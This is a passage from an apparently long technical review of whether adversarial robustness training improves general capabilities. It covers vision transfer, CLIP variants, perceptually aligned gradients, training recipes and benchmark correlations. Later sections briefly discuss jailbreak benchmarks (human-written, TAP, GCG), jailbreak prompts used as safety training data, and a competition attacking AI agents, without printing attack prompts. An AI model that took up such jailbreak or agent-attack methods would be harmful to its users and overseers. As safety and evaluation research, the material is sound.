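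All six datasets contain small images that the researchers enlarged, so the resolution effect probably contributed here too. The gains were largest on house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs.

Random noise accounted for part of the benefit of adversarial training. Utrera and colleagues trained another network on ImageNet with random noise limited to the same Euclidean length as the attack. It transferred better than the ordinary network on every dataset but less well than the adversarially trained ones, so the attack's direction also helped. Networks trained with a one-step attack transferred almost as well as those trained with a 20-step attack, and using one step cuts the computation for pretraining from about 21 times the ordinary amount to about twice.

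### Whether robustness itself transfers

A network could pass on useful features without passing on its robustness. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, fine-tuned pretrained networks for object detection and for labelling every pixel of a scene, then applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to the test images. They measured the share of the clean score that each model lost:

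$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{average score on corrupted images}}{\text{score on clean images}}$$

Yamada and Otani used four of the public ResNet-50s from Salman and colleagues, adversarially trained with perturbation budgets from 0.1 to 5. Networks trained with larger budgets had lower scores on clean images, but their scores dropped less on corrupted ones. The network with a budget of 0.1 was the most robust of the four on corrupted ImageNet images, yet it had the largest drop on both new tasks. They conclude that adversarial training does not help robustness transfer.

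In their results, the networks trained against stronger attacks lost a smaller share of their scores, which could also support the opposite conclusion. But a model can lose a smaller share and still be worse on both kinds of image. For example, a model that falls from 30 to 22 loses 27%, while one that falls from 40 to 28 loses 30%.

Architecture mattered more than robustness training. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix kept some of its robustness to corruption after full fine-tuning, but Swin-T, a transformer of similar size with no special robustness training, had smaller drops on both tasks. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 instead, the ordinary ResNet-50 was more robust than those trained for robustness.

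### Bird recordings from new places

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* trained networks on recordings that mostly feature one bird, then tested them on the same task using continuous recordings from fixed microphones, which contain background noise and overlapping calls. The networks were ConvNeXt, a standard convolutional network, and AudioProtoPNet, which adds a layer that compares each sound with learned examples. Scores are average precision, averaged over species, with ordinary training listed first and adversarial training second.

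| Test recordings | ConvNeXt | AudioProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon basin | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Hawaii | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.50 |
| Europe | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Northeastern United States | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| Sierra Nevada | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Average | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.42 |

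The gains were larger, at 0.09 and 0.10, on the recordings the researchers used to choose the budget. The improvement also depends on the measure. The share of clips where the network's top guess was right rose only from 56% to 57% for ConvNeXt and from 54% to 57% for AudioProtoPNet.

The attack on the input may not be the main cause of the improvement. An attack budget of 0.001, a hundredth of the chosen budget, already produced about two thirds of the gain on the recordings used to choose the budget. The training method also moves the network's weights in a harmful direction, much as sharpness-aware minimization does. The study compares only the full combination with ordinary training, so sharpness-aware minimization alone might have achieved much of the improvement.

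### Vision-language encoders

Many current systems that handle images start from an encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. For a batch of pairs, let $s_{ik}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $k$. Training lowers

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a learned scale, along with a matching term for each caption. The loss is small when each image is closer to its own caption than to the others. CLIP can then classify images without further training by comparing them with the names of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification.

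Adversarial training takes so much computation that researchers first applied it to already trained CLIP models, fine-tuning them on ImageNet, which made the encoder less general. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method, TeCoA, raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 80.1%. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, it lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 47.6%. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes this kind of loss of generality to the mismatch between fine-tuning on a classification dataset and CLIP's original training on captions. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) fine-tunes on richer text descriptions and reports a better balance between clean and robust accuracy, but still treats the two as a trade-off.

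Wang and colleagues instead used attacks throughout the image encoder's pretraining. For each batch, the attack altered the images to match the wrong captions, and the encoder learned to match them to the correct ones. To save computation, training began with small images and two attack steps and ended with larger images and four steps. The table compares the zero-shot scores of the resulting encoder, ΔCLIP, with those of OpenAI's CLIP at the same final image size.

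| Test | CLIP | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renderings) | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| Sketches | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| Finding the image for a caption (COCO) | 37.1% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet under attack | 0% | 60.0% |

ΔCLIP is far more robust and much more general than the adversarially fine-tuned encoders. On clean data, it does better on drawings and captions but worse on ordinary and difficult photographs.

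The gains may not come from adversarial training either. ΔCLIP is a larger model, trained on a different and larger set of images, and AI wrote half of the captions. Data alone can make differences of this size. An ordinary encoder with CLIP's design, trained on a different set of 400 million images, scored 24 points lower than CLIP on ImageNet-A and 6.5 points higher at finding images for COCO captions. To isolate the effect of the attacks, Wang and colleagues would have needed to compare ΔCLIP with an ordinary encoder of the same size trained on the same data.

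They also used ΔCLIP as the image encoder in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and continued adversarial training on LLaVA. The resulting model gave fewer false descriptions than versions of LLaVA built on the adversarially fine-tuned encoders. The same training failed completely with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

The transfer gains reported in 2020 came from networks pretrained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Pretraining on hundreds of millions of varied images may already provide much of the generality that adversarial training added to those networks. ΔCLIP's results are consistent with a small benefit, no benefit or a small loss compared with ordinary pretraining on the same data.

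## Comparisons of robust models' features with human perception

Adversarially trained networks may transfer well partly because they learn features closer to those people use. The pixel changes that most alter a prediction look like noise in an ordinary image classifier, but in a robust one they tend to follow the outlines of objects or add recognizable parts of another class. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. It makes a classifier easier to interpret and usable for generating images, although dedicated generators do this much better.

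### Gradients and inverted representations

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels as images. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. The researchers also ran PGD attacks with budgets much larger than those used in training. Attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original images, while attacks on robust networks often produced plausible members of another class.

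One proposed explanation for why robust models' features align better with human perception is that people ignore small pixel changes, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore them too. Changing the network's prediction then tends to require a change that a person would also notice.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked inside the network. Let $R(x)$ be the list of numbers that a network computes for image $x$ just before its final layer. Starting from one image $x_1$, they searched for a change that would give it the same representation as another image $x_2$:

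$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

The altered image could match the representation of $x_2$ in an ordinary ResNet-50 and still look almost exactly like $x_1$, but in a robust ResNet-50 it came to resemble $x_2$, even when $x_2$ belonged to a class absent from the training data. The effect extends well beyond the small perturbations that the network was trained to resist, because a close match required a much larger change.

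Engstrom and colleagues also altered images to increase a single number in $R(x)$. In robust networks, increasing each number produced the same recognizable feature from many different starting images. In ordinary networks, the results were usually meaningless to people. Most of this evidence is pictures that readers must judge for themselves.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that ordinary networks use real patterns in the data that people can't perceive. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if

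$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0,$$

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust, like the faint features in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. To test whether such features help on real images, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled:

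1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels in the ordinary way.
5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal.

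| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10%. The result with fixed targets is especially striking because a network that had learned dogs' visible features would label every dog in the test set as a cat. The network did much better than chance, so it must have learned from the faint perturbations.

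Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with good clean accuracy and some robustness. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, a network trained on them had almost no robustness.

Several replies narrowed the conclusion. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features. With random targets, this leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. It is a less likely explanation with fixed targets, because the much stronger visible features favour the wrong answer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier. They do not transfer to other networks, and training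 on them does not produce a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recognises both kinds of adversarial example and calls the kind Nakkiran constructed "adversarial bugs".

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues accept that some architectures may not learn these features. Their experiments are good evidence that useful non-robust features exist, but not that these features cause every adversarial example.

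This account also explains why robust gradients look meaningful. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for two normally distributed classes, that robust training can bring the gradient closer to the line joining the class averages. In the earlier example, the two features are equally informative, but one has ten times the scale of the other. The best ordinary classifier gives the small feature ten times the weight of the large one, so its gradient points 79 degrees away from the line joining the averages. The best robust classifier's gradient is only about 5 degrees away, but its clean accuracy is about seven points lower.

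Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a model that relies on non-robust features can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. Adversarial training makes faithful explanations easier to understand by changing which features the model uses, but some of the features it gives up are predictive.

### Aligned gradients from other kinds of training

Methods other than adversarial training can also produce aligned gradients. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found them with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its answers on many noisy copies of an image. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) showed that training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients made them significantly more robust.

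More robustness does not always improve alignment. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found aligned gradients in moderately robust models but not in weakly or excessively robust ones. The aligned gradients resembled the score of the data, the direction of pixel changes that makes an image more probable. A model that learns what images look like might therefore acquire similar gradients without adversarial training. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) trained one network both to classify images and to model their distribution, which made it considerably more robust. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that such networks match people most closely at an intermediate mix of the two goals.

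Meaningful-looking gradients can even occur with no robustness at all. A classifier turns its class scores $f_k(x)$ into probabilities by

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_y(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+g(x)}},$$

so adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score changes no prediction. It does change the gradients of the scores, and a developer could choose $g$ to make them look like almost anything. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites this weakness as a reason to prefer robust classifiers when gradients matter. The gradients of the loss, which Tsipras and colleagues displayed, do not change when $g$ is added.

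### Metamers, shape and brain recordings

A metamer is an image that differs physically from another but produces the same response. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until a network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a real photograph. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. People would recognize a network's metamers if the network discarded only information that human perception also discards.

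People recognized metamers from the early layers of ten ordinarily trained networks, including five trained on larger datasets, but were close to chance on metamers from the last layers. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable for every image network tested, while training with random noise of the same size did not. Adversarial training also made metamers more recognizable for most of the speech-recognition networks. But people still recognized metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks much less reliably than natural images.

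Robustness itself does not seem to make metamers more recognizable. Across 26 image networks, robustness correlated with metamer recognition at 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet. The version designed to avoid distortions when shrinking its internal images had much more recognizable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex.

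Metamers that people recognized were usually also recognizable to other networks. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove quirks of individual networks, which would make the networks more like people and each other.

People recognize objects mostly by shape, whereas ordinary networks depend heavily on texture. Training on photographs repainted as artworks makes networks rely more on shape, but it did not make metamers more recognizable to people in either architecture that Feather and colleagues tested. The training also lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy in the augmentation experiments.

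Comparisons with brain recordings are inconclusive. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) cites earlier findings that adversarially trained networks match activity in the primate visual system more closely than ordinary ones. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between metamer recognition and scores on a standard benchmark for four visual brain areas after correcting for multiple tests. The scores differed little between networks, so the benchmark may not be sensitive enough to detect the improvement.

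*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examined the set of images that a network assigns to a concept. These sets had fewer dimensions in more robust networks, making them closer to human perception. Images drawn from CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, so training on hundreds of millions of captioned images had not removed the mismatch with human perception.

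### Perturbations that change human judgements

If robust networks perceive images as people do, attacks on them should also affect people. Gaziv and colleagues used ResNet-50s to alter pictures of animals, showed each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked people to choose among nine categories. When the perturbations were designed to fool a robust network and had a Euclidean length of 30, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same size designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect.

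Changes to a picture generated using a robust network could also steer people towards a chosen category. People picked that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Moving the original picture the same distance towards a real picture of the target category had no such effect, so the network's changes were unusually efficient.

These changes are small only compared with the differences between natural photographs. A perturbation of length 30 is ten times the maximum used to train the network and, spread evenly, would change each colour value by about 20 of 255 brightness levels. People still needed perturbations about twice as strong as the robust networks did to make as many errors. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) extends this work to images near a network's decision boundaries, about which people often disagree.

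### Image synthesis compared with dedicated generators

Because following a robust classifier's gradient adds recognizable features, the classifier can also generate images. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did this in three steps:

1. Fit a normal distribution to the training images of a class.
2. Draw a blurry starting image from it.
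3. Use PGD to lower the loss for that class, staying within a fixed distance of the starting image.

They measured quality with the Inception Score,

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big)\Big),$$

which is high when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. BigGAN was the leading dedicated generator at the time.

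| Images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 331.9 | 11.2 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 9.22 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 7.5 |

The ImageNet score probably overstates the quality of the robust classifier's images. These images are in effect adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks and so make the scoring classifier overconfident. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better. The robust classifier's FID was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Dedicated generators have since improved further, and *RIGID* (2024) lists an FID of 2.80 for the generator DiT-XL/2.

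FID can also fall substantially without any improvement in the images, as *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) showed by matching the mix of predicted classes. *AdvFD* (2026) therefore also tests generators with image encoders that were not used to train the generators.

Santurkar and colleagues used the same method to fill in missing regions, turn sketches into pictures and sharpen images. They compared only the sharpened images with known originals. The sharpened images scored 21.53 on a standard scale of pixel accuracy, compared with 21.30 for a simple interpolation formula. The ImageNet classifier used to generate the pictures was only 45% accurate at classifying images, so producing recognizable features does not require an especially accurate classifier.

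### Hybrid models and guidance since 2022

Recent hybrids try to combine classification, robustness and generation in one network. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, train a network to give clean and adversarial images similar probabilities while also modelling what real images look like. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
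|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| Their best hybrid | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |
| Strongest earlier hybrid without adversarial training | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |

The network without adversarial training was the most accurate and made the best images, and Jiang and colleagues say that adversarial training slightly reduces image quality. The comparison with adversarial training alone also depends on how the starting images are chosen. Another robust classifier in the same study had an FID of 30.74 with one method and 177.92 with another. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, use PGD for the generative part as well, because the usual way of training such hybrids is unstable.

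Robust classifiers have been more useful as guides for dedicated generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise step by step, and a classifier's gradient can push each step towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that a robust classifier gave more informative gradients and better pictures than an ordinary one. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* applies the same idea to a newer kind of generator. This is the clearest capability gain from aligned gradients, but most of the picture quality comes from the generator, and many image generators now use guidance that needs no separate classifier.

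## Observation of released models through training recipes and benchmark correlations

While experiments show what a robustness technique can do, published training recipes give some evidence of whether the developers of leading models found it worth using. Researchers have also compared many finished models to see whether the more capable ones are more robust, but these comparisons provide little evidence about what made the models capable.

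### Worst-case methods in record-setting models

Between 2019 and 2021, three models set accuracy records for training on ImageNet without outside data, each with the help of a worst-case method. AdvProp reached 85.5%, MaxUp 85.8% and SAM 86.5%. The SAM record belongs to the NFNets, a family of convolutional networks introduced in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021). Brock, De and colleagues mainly aimed to train large networks without batch normalization.

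NFNet-F5 reached 86.0% without SAM, already a record, and 86.3% with it, about 150 more correct answers on the 50,000 validation images. The largest network, F6, reached 86.5% with SAM. Brock and colleagues gave no result for F6 without SAM, so SAM's contribution can be measured only on F5. That comparison is rough because the 86.0% is an average over three training runs and the 86.3% is not.

The researchers also found that SAM worked equally well when they computed the first of its two gradients on only a fifth of each batch, which lengthened training by 20% to 40% instead of 100%. The benefit disappeared when they computed the first gradient on different images from the second.

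For networks as large as F5, SAM was a better use of extra training time than a bigger network. F5 took 35% longer per training step than F4, the next smaller network, and was only 0.1 points more accurate. Adding SAM to F5 made each step 40% longer and raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

Mixup, which its inventors designed partly to make networks less sensitive to adversarial examples, contributed more than SAM. Brock and colleagues added augmentations one at a time to four smaller NFNets. Mixup came first and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. RandAugment, which applies random image operations, then added 1.0 to 1.7 points, and CutMix added 0.1 to 0.7. The order may have favoured mixup, since these methods overlap. On EfficientNets, adding mixup and CutMix to RandAugment brought no further gain.

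Pretraining had a much larger effect than any of these. F4 reached 85.9% when trained on ImageNet alone and 89.2% when first pretrained on 300 million labelled images. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained network with SAM but used only simple crops and flips during pretraining. They suggested that strong regularization may be unnecessary or even harmful with so much data.

The best-known case in language is DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE in 2021. Its developers perturbed word embeddings during fine-tuning, much as in SMART and ALUM. DeBERTa also had 1.5 billion weights and a new attention design, so its SuperGLUE result alone does not show how much the perturbations helped.

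### The recipes of two open language models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of language models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The developers used Muon, a newer optimizer, for most of the weights and AdamW for the rest. They do not report using SAM, embedding noise or adversarial perturbation in pretraining.

They did have to deal with sudden jumps in the training loss. They capped extreme values inside the network and, after a jump, temporarily used slightly older weights to decide which parts of the network should process each token. These measures keep training stable, but they don't involve searching for a worst case.

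In post-training, the DeepSeek developers simulated storing some weights in four bits so that the model could adapt to the rounding errors. SAM also looked promising for handling such errors in experiments by Watts and colleagues. A developer who already trains with the rounding errors may have less use for SAM.

*DeepSeek-V4* uses adversarially filtered datasets as tests. Before post-training, its largest model scored 88.0% on HellaSwag and 81.5% on WinoGrande, compared with 95.6% and 94.0% for people.

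With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for language models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The training data for their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, included adversarial prompts written in ordinary text. WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes disguised harmful requests, supplied 41,100 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples (1.8%) for the smaller version. It also supplied 2.8% of the prompts for preference training on pairs of answers.

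To test how each kind of fine-tuning data affects general benchmarks, the researchers trained a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 safety examples added, including jailbreak prompts. The average over nine benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 40.9, which looks like a small capability gain from safety data.

Most of that gain came from the AI-judged AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The average of the other eight benchmarks rose by only about a quarter of a point, and both coding scores fell. Adding ordinary conversations instead of safety data raised AlpacaEval to 38.5 and the overall average to 44.2. The model had probably been trained on too little conversation, which either kind of data could supply.

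In reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues dropped any problem on which all of the model's attempts earned the same reward. This selects problems by difficulty, but it removes the hardest ones as well as the easiest, whereas the filters behind HellaSwag and WinoGrande removed only easy material.

| Model and training stage | Technique related to robustness research | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
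| NFNet-F5 and F6, ImageNet training | SAM and mixup | Accuracy |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuning | Perturbed word embeddings | Accuracy |
| DeepSeek-V4, pretraining | None described | |
| Olmo 3 Think, fine-tuning and preference training | Jailbreak prompts | Safe answers |
| Olmo 3 Think, reinforcement learning | Selection of problems by difficulty | Efficient learning |

The two older models were trained with worst-case perturbations to raise accuracy, whereas the adversarial material in Olmo 3 is mainly for safety training. Two recent language models are a small sample, but research on embedding attacks has also shifted from accuracy to defence.

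Cost is one reason a developer might avoid SAM in pretraining. The main pretraining phase of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 980,000 GPU-hours, or nearly $2 million at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Using SAM for the whole phase would roughly double that. Using it for only the last tenth would add about $200,000, a reasonable expense if the benefits that Watts and colleagues found in small models also appear in larger ones.

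### Undisclosed recipes

Most companies with closed models publish far less than this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 to 40 over two releases, according to the 2026 AI Index, cited in *Frontier Lag* (2026).

A detailed training recipe with no mention of a technique is fairly good evidence that the developers did not use it. A closed company's silence is much weaker evidence, because the company has commercial reasons to keep a useful method secret.

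Published weights would not be enough to determine whether a model was trained with these techniques either. Researchers could measure how flat the loss is around the weights, but flatness can result from a high learning rate as well as from SAM. There is no known way to tell reliably from a finished model whether it was trained on perturbed embeddings or adversarial images.

### How to measure a capabilities correlation

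Ren and colleagues compared finished models instead of recipes to find out which safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. A developer could raise scores on those benchmarks just by building a bigger model, then present the result as progress on safety.

For language models, the method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of $m$ models on $b$ capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1.
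2. Find the first principal component, the combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most.
3. Use it to give each model a single capabilities score.
4. Rank the models by this score and by a safety benchmark, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

If $B_{ik}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $k$, and $v_k$ is the weight of that benchmark in the first principal component, the capabilities score is

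$$C_i=\sum_{k=1}^{b} B_{ik}\,v_k .$$

With two positively correlated benchmarks, both get the same weight, so the score is proportional to their sum. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense. The single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results across their 26 chat models.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties,

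$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)} .$$

The correlation is 100% when the two rankings are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 80%. For image models, the capabilities score was ImageNet accuracy.

### Results for robustness benchmarks

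AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ contain language tasks from GLUE with typos, replaced words and other changes designed to mislead models. The three jailbreak tests disguise harmful requests. People wrote the disguises for one test, a language model wrote them for the second (TAP), and a gradient search found them for the third (GCG). A higher score means greater robustness in every row.

| Robustness benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
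|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by a model (TAP) | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Jailbreaks found by gradient search (GCG) | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 97.9% | |
| PGD attacks on ImageNet | −41.8% | |

For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Adversarial NLI, for which people wrote examples to fool BERT and RoBERTa, therefore behaves like an ordinary capability benchmark in these much larger models. Its correlation with the capabilities score is close to that of the knowledge test MMLU (83.2%), which is one of the score's 12 components. The adversarially filtered HellaSwag and WinoGrande are also components, with correlations of 84.9% and 88.7%.

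The perturbations in AdvGLUE also did not separate robustness from capability. AdvGLUE had a 65.5% correlation with capability, close to the 61.7% for the original GLUE tasks.

The negative figures for jailbreaks are less certain. If capability and jailbreak resistance were unrelated, a sample of 26 independent models would still show a correlation stronger than about 39% in either direction one time in twenty. Only the TAP correlation is stronger than that. The models are also not independent, since eight belong to the Qwen1.5 family. A weak model may also seem safe because it cannot carry out the harmful request.

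The jailbreak tests use the same attacks on every model. Among the benchmarks in the table, only the PGD test fits a new attack to each model, and its correlation depends heavily on which models Ren and colleagues included. Of the 64 models on their list, 52 are versions of four networks, most of them adversarially trained by Salman and colleagues with different perturbation budgets. The −41.8% correlation may therefore mostly reflect the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy within adversarial training. It is weak evidence about whether more accurate ordinary networks are easier to attack.

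### The effect of the measure

Two measures of the same safety property can correlate very differently with capability. Calibration error had a 15.2% correlation with accuracy across image models and 20.1% across chat models. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had correlations of 98.5% and 95.5%.

Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts. If $c$ is the model's confidence and $a(c)$ is its accuracy at that confidence, the score is

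$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[a(c)(1-a(c))\big].$$

The first part of the Brier score is the squared calibration error, and the second mostly depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.16 and about 0.05, so the more accurate model looks better.

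Robustness measures have similar problems. Ren and colleagues note that early work on corruption robustness proposed measures that control for ordinary accuracy, but later work increasingly used measures that do not.

### Why a high correlation does not show spillover

People disagree about whether adversarial robustness research is capabilities research, and Ren and colleagues set out arguments on both sides. One argument for this view is that a more robust model must have better internal representations and should therefore generalize better. An argument against it is that robustness to rare attacks may do little for average performance, just as resistance to poison does not make a person noticeably more intelligent. Ren and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the benchmark.

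Benchmark correlations show which robustness scores rise with general ability, but they don't measure spillover, the effect of robustness training on general ability. A high correlation could arise because more capable models handle hard examples better, because robustness techniques made the models more capable, or because larger models and more data raised both scores.

The evidence favours general ability and scale as the causes. Adversarial NLI is even more closely correlated with training compute than with the capabilities score. The models also range from half a billion weights to 180 billion, and one of the largest would beat one of the smallest on almost any test of language understanding, whether or not its developers had used a robustness technique.

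Correlations would miss some kinds of spillover. If a robustness technique had raised every model's capabilities score by the same amount, no model's rank would change, so every correlation would be the same as without it. To estimate the technique's effect, researchers need otherwise similar models trained with and without it, such as the two versions of NFNet-F5.

A negative correlation does not rule out spillover either. AdvProp raised the accuracy of large image networks, even though accuracy and robustness to PGD attacks are negatively correlated in this study.

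A high correlation shows that a benchmark is a poor measure of differential safety progress. It may also mean that the problem will shrink as models improve, in which case Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist.

### Later studies of capability and robustness

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Their results support the general finding of Ren and colleagues. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in their own category, although some of these correlations were negative.

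They also found that the way a benchmark is scored affects its correlations with other benchmarks. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models more similarly than two on the same subject. Scoring by an AI judge had an especially strong effect. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests.

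Some of the difference between the earlier correlations may come from how the benchmarks are scored. Adversarial NLI has fixed answers, like most of the benchmarks in the capabilities score, while a jailbreak test requires a judgement about whether a free-form answer is harmful.

The choice of models also affects the correlation. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested resistance to 50 harmful prompts, each disguised in three published ways, and measured capability with two knowledge tests. The correlation between resistance and capability was 8% across 21 models and 34% across 41 (uncertainty range 3% to 60%). Ren and colleagues had found −31.4% for human-written jailbreaks, using older models and different prompts.

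Correlations between benchmarks can be misleading when they are computed from only a few models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −64% between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

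Studies of AI agents have found weak links between capability and robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to attack agents, in which more capable models were somewhat harder to attack overall, with many exceptions. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different rates of successful attack. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but hardly helped o3-mini.

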